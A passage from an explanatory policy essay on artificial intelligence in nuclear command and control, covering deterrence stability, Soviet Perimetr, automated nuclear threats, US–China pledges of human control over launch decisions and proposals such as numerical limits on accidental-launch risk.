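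The point about garrisons is strong, but it doesn't apply to submarines already at sea, and a state that saw a crisis coming would probably disperse its launchers. Winter-Levy expects large defense projects such as the interceptors to take years and to be visible, which gives rivals time to respond. But rivals might not notice if a state got better at analyzing intelligence it already collects. He and Lalwani therefore treat very rapid AI progress as the main exception to their conclusion. If one side's abilities improved faster than the other could adapt, there might be a dangerous period.

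Command networks may be the weakest point. Some bunkers lie 700 meters underground, where even a direct nuclear hit might not destroy them, but depth does not protect their software from cyberattack. Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to interfere with retaliation, perhaps by delaying it while other forces hunted for the defender's weapons. However, the attacker could not test the malware on the real network, and keeping access would risk discovery. Levite and colleagues warned that discovery alone could start a crisis.

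Program scholars have published little that answers Winter-Levy and Lalwani directly. The closest is Acton and Panda (2026), in *Nuclear Weapons and the Future of American Power*. They write that new technology may threaten US nuclear forces and, even more, the systems that command them. They also describe the American dispute over damage limitation. Supporters think destroying most of an enemy's arsenal would be very valuable, since losing two cities is not the same as losing twenty. Critics reply that enough weapons would always survive to cause a catastrophe, and that rivals would build more to make sure of it. Acton and Panda don't try to settle the dispute because there is, fortunately, almost no evidence. In his preface, Acton sides with those who doubt that damage limitation would work.

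Fear of an AI attack on command systems can shorten decision time even if the attack would fail. A state that expects such an attack may want fewer steps before it can retaliate, according to *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence* (2025), a summary of Winter-Levy and Lalwani's analysis by the Bulgarian outlet Fakti. The state might delegate launch authority to lower ranks, cut radio contact to avoid interception, or drive its launchers faster. These measures protect its ability to retaliate but make an accident more likely.

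### The pressure to keep up

A state could also automate because it believes its rivals are doing so. Ankit Panda now chairs a group on this subject, the AI-NC3 Competitive Dynamics Working Group, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Ankit Panda* page. The institute, a separate think tank, held a workshop on AI in NC3 in April 2025. It is now in a second phase, with four working groups and support from Longview Philanthropy, according to its *competitive AI* page. On Panda's podcast in September 2026, he and Philip Reiner, the institute's chief executive, discussed what happens when AI moves faster than a nuclear culture built on caution.

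The Irregular Warfare Center describes a three-way competition in which the United States, China and Russia are each building AI into their nuclear infrastructure "at speed". The public record does not support a claim that strong. Even so, secrecy may add to competitive pressure, because a planner who cannot see what a rival has installed may assume the worst.

The strength of the pressure should depend on how much a state thinks it would lose by being slower. In conventional combat, the faster side can win, but a state whose submarines would survive an attack gains much less from a quick nuclear decision, because it can retaliate hours or days later. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz (2026) similarly argues that states confident in their second-strike capability are less likely to adopt AI in ways that risk escalation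 at machine speed. If he is right, an American effort to find Chinese launchers with AI could push Beijing toward the kind of automation that Washington least wants.

### Perimetr and automated threats

Perimetr, the semi-automated Soviet system also known as Perimeter or Dead Hand, was meant to guarantee retaliation even if an American strike killed the country's leaders. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) write in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that the system monitored Soviet territory for a nuclear attack and checked whether it could still reach the leadership. If it detected an attack and got no answer, launch authority passed automatically to a lower-level officer who operated the system. That officer could refuse to launch, a safeguard missing from Ford's description of a more fully automatic machine that would fire the remaining arsenal itself. Ford believes Russia still has the system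 in service.

In principle, a system like this relieves time pressure. A leader who is sure of retaliation after death has less reason to launch on an uncertain warning. But the danger then comes from the sensors and communication links, which could fail together in an earthquake or a cyberattack. Levite and colleagues cite Dead Hand as an example of how a measure meant to make a command system more robust can increase the risk. Britain prepares for the loss of its leadership without automation. Its submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which commanders open only if they judge that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country.

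Perimetr was defensive, but Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz are concerned with how a state could also automate a nuclear threat to coerce another. Nuclear threats between nuclear powers are usually hard to believe, because carrying one out would invite devastating retaliation. A threat is easier to believe if a machine will carry it out even when the leader has second thoughts.

Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea in a survey experiment with members of the British parliament and the general public. In the scenario, Russia invades Estonia and threatens NATO countries, including Britain, with nuclear attack if they come to Estonia's aid. Respondents found the threat more credible when Russia had automated it, and were more willing to back down. Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend such a system, which they call incredibly dangerous, but they warn that it may tempt governments because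 it could work.

The experiment shows how people react when told that the automation exists. A real government would have to prove to a rival that the system exists and that it has no secret off switch, and the rival would have good reason to doubt both claims. Ford thinks that fully autonomous nuclear systems are unlikely because leaders would not want to give up the decision. He makes an exception for a full-scale nuclear war already under way, when destroying the enemy's remaining weapons might become a mostly mechanical task.

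Panda interviewed both men about their article in *Automating Nuclear Threats in the Age of AI* (2026), but the episode's public summary does not include his own view. He and Acton have made a related argument about low-yield nuclear weapons, which some officials want to make US promises to allies more believable. They write that if foreign leaders doubt a president would use nuclear weapons for an ally, more options will not help, because the president could decline to use those too. Automated launch is meant to remove that doubt by taking away the president's ability to decline, but this also takes away the chance to stop a launch that began with a mistake.

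## Promises to keep humans in control

On November 16, 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met for 90 minutes in Lima, Peru, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. It was their last meeting before Donald Trump took office, as NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI and nuclear* (2024) reported. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), both men affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024) uses the same wording, except that the presidents "stressed" the need rather than affirmed it.

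Neither version of the sentence mentions AI, but both governments put it in a paragraph about AI, and only that placement shows that AI was what they thought might take control away from humans. The Americans added that the leaders wanted to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner", a line the Chinese version lacks. A year earlier, in Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI 'risk and safety' talks with China* (2023), Tong Zhao said that China often resists endorsing "responsible" practices for new military technology because it considers the word politically charged. That may explain the omission, but the Chinese summary is also briefer about AI safety in general, so the omission may mean little.

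Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, explained the statement to reporters that day. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), he called it the first of its kind between the two countries. He saw no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons to AI, but he worried about a long-term risk that two nuclear powers with advanced AI would be unable to agree on "basically anything" in either field. On this account, reaching an agreement mattered more than its content. Sullivan did not predict further steps, and he had no assurance that Trump would carry the promise forward.

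A reporter asked Sullivan what had changed since China refused to endorse a similar text in Seoul that autumn. Sullivan said only that the two sides had no agreement at their 2023 summit and now had one.

### What the promise leaves open

The Lima promise of human control covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Suppose one program merges satellite and radar data and reports an attack, a second recommends a response, and the president accepts it three minutes later. This would keep the promise because a human made the decision, even if automation bias made it close to automatic. The promise also doesn't cover targeting. Software could draw up the target list in advance, or reassign missiles after the order, and a human would still have decided to use nuclear weapons.

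Governments have also not agreed on what "human control" means. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a study for SIPRI, notes that one country may equate it with a human "in the loop" and another with a human "on the loop". The first term usually means that a system waits for a person's approval, and the second that it acts unless a person stops it, so an "on the loop" system could launch a nuclear weapon without anyone approving it. The term "NC3" is ambiguous too, since American officials use it for a broad set of infrastructure that includes warning and planning, while in China it refers mainly to software for technical command systems.

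Years of talks on autonomous conventional weapons show how much a definition can matter. Breaking Defense reported that China counts a weapon as autonomous only if no human oversees it and nobody can switch it off. China can therefore support a ban that would prohibit almost nothing a military is likely to build. Russia objects to any discussion of "meaningful" control or of degrees of human involvement, according to Su and colleagues. The United States prefers to talk about human judgment.

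The Lima sentence includes no means of verification. Satellite images can show how many missile silos a country has, but not what software an officer is using or how much the officer relies on it. The promise also has no legal force, so a later president could abandon it without withdrawing from a treaty.

Britain, France and the United States had already gone further in a 2022 paper for the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), promising human control over all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. That wording, which General Cotton later echoed, could also cover warning. The United States put the same language into the February 2023 draft of a declaration on military AI that it wanted other countries to endorse, then took it out. Bonnie Jenkins, the State Department official in charge, said that many governments had welcomed the passage,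 but that the subject needed "much more discussion" and she did not want it to become a stumbling block. By November, 45 other countries had endorsed the declaration without it.

The positions of the nine nuclear-armed states differ a good deal. The table follows Su and colleagues, who surveyed them in October 2025.

| State | Public position on human control |
|---|---|
| Britain, France, United States | Joint paper in 2022; endorsed the 2024 Seoul "Blueprint for Action", which calls for human control and involvement in nuclear decisions |
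| China | Lima statement with the United States in 2024 |
| Pakistan | Endorsed the Seoul blueprint |
| Russia | No clear official stance, though Russian experts broadly favor keeping humans central |
| India | No clear official stance, though retired officers have called for human oversight |
| Israel, North Korea | No clear official stance |

### Where governments should discuss it

Before Biden and Xi met in California in November 2023, the South China Morning Post reported that they were about to pledge a ban on AI in the control of nuclear warheads. Zhao told Breaking Defense that the two sides "may not be there yet" on a formal agreement. He was right about that meeting, which produced only a plan for expert talks. The Lima meeting also fell well short of a formal agreement, producing only one sentence in two separate summaries.

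Zhao also thought China's diplomacy on military AI aimed mainly to counter American efforts to set the rules. China seemed reluctant to give the UN General Assembly a larger role, he said, and preferred an expert group in Geneva that works by consensus, so any state there can block a result.

In *The Risk of Bringing AI Discussions Into High-Level Nuclear Dialogues*, Lindsay Rand (2024) questioned whether diplomats should discuss AI in the main nuclear forums at all. She was writing in August, three months before Lima and just after delegates had met in Geneva to prepare for the next NPT review conference. Recent meetings of this kind had been bitter, but the call for more dialogue on AI seemed unanimous. Supporters hoped that a shared interest in managing AI would revive nuclear diplomacy. Some observers also wanted the P5, the five nuclear-weapon states that the treaty recognizes, to issue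 a joint statement on human responsibility for nuclear decisions.

Rand feared that AI would instead get caught up in existing quarrels. Russia had repeatedly refused arms control talks with the United States because it would not separate them from the war in Ukraine. A state that felt its nuclear forces were exposed might do the same with AI. It could argue that the missiles aimed at those forces required it to make faster decisions, perhaps with AI's help, and refuse to discuss command systems until its rival gave up some of the missiles. The rival would probably refuse, which would make the disputes over both missiles and AI harder to solve, and discussing AI would have taken time from other nuclear business.

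She also worried that vague talk that makes AI sound revolutionary could alarm governments and encourage an arms race. Governments that want to lead the world in AI would have less reason to cooperate if the talks looked like an attempt to restrain innovation.

Rand proposed a separate forum where AI engineers and strategists would join the diplomats. It would start with narrow, technical subjects, such as using AI to analyze satellite images for arms control verification and settling disputes over what the software finds. Participants would develop a shared vocabulary and agree on ways to evaluate AI for each use. Rand considered AI in nuclear command and control too contentious and ill-defined for a first topic, so it would come later. The forum's findings could eventually inform NPT and P5 meetings, and individual governments could also act on them. Rand wanted policymakers to learn the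 basics before they discussed AI in closed official meetings.

The Lima agreement is a partial counterexample, because two rivals agreed on something about nuclear command. But they did so outside the NPT and the P5, in one narrow sentence that required no concession from either side. This supports Rand's advice about forums and precision, but suggests she was too pessimistic about the topic.

One weakness of her remedy is that disputes can also carry over into a forum dedicated to AI. The United States and China held their first official AI dialogue in Geneva in 2024. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Scott Singer (2026) writes that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls. The talks made no meaningful progress. Singer belongs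 to Carnegie's Technology and International Affairs Program, and his essay is about AI risks in general rather than nuclear command. Rand's model is the same UN expert group whose consensus rule appeals to China, and she concedes that it had not managed to define an autonomous weapon.

The case for a P5 statement has grown stronger since Rand wrote. Four of the five governments have now endorsed human control in some form, and a joint statement would not need the consent of all the NPT's members. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) credits the Lima statement with easing concern that major powers might automate launch decisions. Adding Russia would be especially useful because of Perimetr. But if Russia's signature is the only one missing, Moscow can ask for something in return for signing, the kind of bargaining Rand warned about.

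The NPT review conference ended in May 2026 without an agreed outcome document, even though its chair had cut the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles, according to Perry World House (2026). A forum that could not agree on those principles was unlikely to produce detailed rules for AI, so Rand's advice not to depend on it looks sound. The failure is weaker evidence for her prediction that AI would become a bargaining chip, because the conference had plenty of other disputes.

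Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House draw nearly the opposite lesson from the same failure. They think concern about AI has created momentum that nuclear diplomacy lacks, and that states may find it easier to agree on AI in nuclear systems than on other AI or nuclear questions. They have started a project to seek measures that Beijing and Washington might both accept. Lima is the best evidence for their view so far, though it was also the easiest case.

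### Why the NPT is hard to copy

Some people want a binding AI treaty, and the NPT is a natural model. In his background paper for the Federation of American Scientists roundtable, Ankit Panda explained the limits of that comparison for treaties on advanced AI in general, such as a proposed international cap on computing power.

One difficulty is deciding what to control. Only two isotopes, one of uranium and one of plutonium, are suitable for the core of a nuclear weapon. Physicists can say roughly how much of either is dangerous, so inspectors can keep accounts of it. It's much harder to say how much computing power, sometimes treated as the AI equivalent, makes a dangerous system, because data, training methods and design matter too. Private firms also make and sell most computing hardware, whereas states have always had a monopoly on the nuclear material in weapons programs.

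The NPT also rests on a bargain. States without nuclear weapons promise never to seek them, and they accept inspections. In return, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the nuclear-armed members promise to work toward disarmament. Panda admires this balance of incentives, though he says it is now under stress. He thinks it would be a "tall task" to find a similar bargain for AI that satisfied countries with advanced systems, countries close to having them, and countries without them.

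Governments might not notice when AI reached the level that a treaty was meant to control. The world learned that the atomic bomb existed when the United States bombed Hiroshima. When the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, American aircraft picked up radioactive traces, but analysts argued about what they meant and President Truman seems to have remained doubtful for years. Panda thinks an AI breakthrough could be even harder to recognize, or that there may be no single breakthrough.

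Perry World House is less worried about private firms. These technologies have commercial origins, so some of the standards and tests for them are already public, and negotiators could refer to these more easily than to classified programs. Its researchers also argue that militaries adopt new technology slowly enough for an agreement to stay relevant for years.

Those public standards would do little to help check a promise of human control over nuclear weapons, because they could describe how to test a model but not show whether a rival had connected that model to its warning system. Computing power is easier to control in that respect, since it depends on large physical machines. Roundtable participants doubted that anyone could build an AI version of the whole nonproliferation system, and favored small agreements and voluntary commitments. For instance, AI companies could refuse to let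 anyone use their models for nuclear launch authority.

### Three summits in 2026

Just before Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, Chatham House, a London think tank, suggested that they could reaffirm the Lima promise and then discuss how AI errors might cause escalation. It is unclear whether they reaffirmed it.

They met again in Washington in September. Their governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, hold a dialogue on AI in November, and sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). These steps could help if one side's software caused an alarming incident, because the other would have someone to call, but they don't limit what either side may automate.

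A different version of the promise followed a third meeting, in Shenzhen in November. On November 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, quotes him as saying "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

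Bessent's version is wider than the Lima statement because it covers conventional operations. He did not mention nuclear weapons, but a nuclear strike would clearly be a major military operation. His version is weaker in one respect, since a person can be "involved" in a decision without controlling it, as when an officer forwards a computer's recommendation. Bessent also referred to both "any military decisions" and "major military actions", which are very different commitments. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement would work. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

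Vladimir Putin joined them for talks during the same trip. EconoTimes' *Trump Leaves China After Summit Pledges Nuclear-Risk Dialogue* (2026) reports that the three countries promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but reached no new arms control agreement. That dialogue would be a natural place to ask Russia for the promise that China has already made.

On July 14, 2026, Zhao took part in a panel in Italy at the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War, according to APLN (2026), a network of Asia-Pacific security experts. The assembly's final declaration called for "meaningful human control" over nuclear decisions and for a treaty against "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command and launch systems. Negotiators would have to define both phrases before anyone could judge whether a government had broken such a treaty.

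### From a promise to a rule

The most specific proposal comes from outside the Carnegie program. In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, Alice Saltini and Pan (2024) argue that a promise to keep a human in the loop creates a false sense of security, because errors can pass through a system whether or not a person is in it. They want governments to set a maximum probability of accidental launch instead, for example less than 1 in 10 million per year.

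The idea of setting measurable goals comes from the regulation of nuclear power. American regulators once mostly prescribed safety features for reactors. They later began to set measurable goals too, and by 1986 they had a benchmark of less than one large radioactive release per million years of reactor operation. The regulators illustrate the approach with a rule that a skydiver's parachute must open above 5,000 feet, which lets the designer choose a ripcord or an automatic device.

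Saltini and Pan would apply this to command systems with an event tree, which follows an initial error through each safeguard that might stop it. The following numbers are invented. Suppose an AI system reports an attack that does not exist once a year. Other systems fail to correct it 1 time in 1,000, operators then miss it 1 time in 100, and a president who receives the warning launches 1 time in 100. The yearly risk is:

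1 × 1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1 in 10 million

That is right at the proposed limit. If the operators come to trust the system and miss 1 error in 5, the risk is 20 times as high, even though just as many humans are in the loop. A rule that only requires a human to be present would still be met, which is the best argument for a numerical limit.

The inputs to this calculation are weak. Engineers have long records of how pumps and valves fail, but nobody has good data on how often a president would act on a false warning. An enemy could also send deceptive signals to a command system, which is not a concern for a reactor. Experience could not confirm the result either. By the rule of thumb for false alarms, it would take about 30 million years without an accidental launch to show with 95% confidence that the risk was below the limit. Saltini and Pan acknowledge that their method handles human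 and organizational failures poorly and that the calculation may be infeasible. They think the attempt would still be worthwhile because it would show how little a promise alone guarantees. A rival could not check the calculation without learning secrets about the command system, so verification would remain as hard as it is now.

Governments could instead write rules about what the human must be able to do. *AI and Nuclear Command*, a November 2026 article published by the Arms Control Association, calls for security agreements that turn the broad principle of human launch authority into working safeguards. Governments could draw on the talks on autonomous conventional weapons. Su and colleagues cite a 2024 UN report that lists abilities a human operator should keep, including having enough information about the system and its surroundings, limiting its tasks and targets, and interrupting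 it or switching it off.

Adapted to nuclear warning, such a rule might require that officers be able to see the satellite and radar data separately, before any model combines them, and to reject the software's assessment without a superior's permission. A government's own inspectors could test both requirements by simulating an attack in an exercise and watching what the officers do.

Published nuclear doctrines show where other countries could apply similar rules. In India, only a political council can authorize nuclear use, and an executive council advises it. India could specify what AI may do for each council. Russia's 2024 doctrine refers to receiving data on missile launches and judging how serious a threat is, and Russia could state that a person must make that judgment. Options from the Federation of American Scientists roundtable include a narrow, defined role for each decision-support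 tool, records that show who was accountable for what, and reports to Congress. The United States could adopt all of these options without waiting for Russia or China, though neither would have much reason to believe American assurances that the rules were working.
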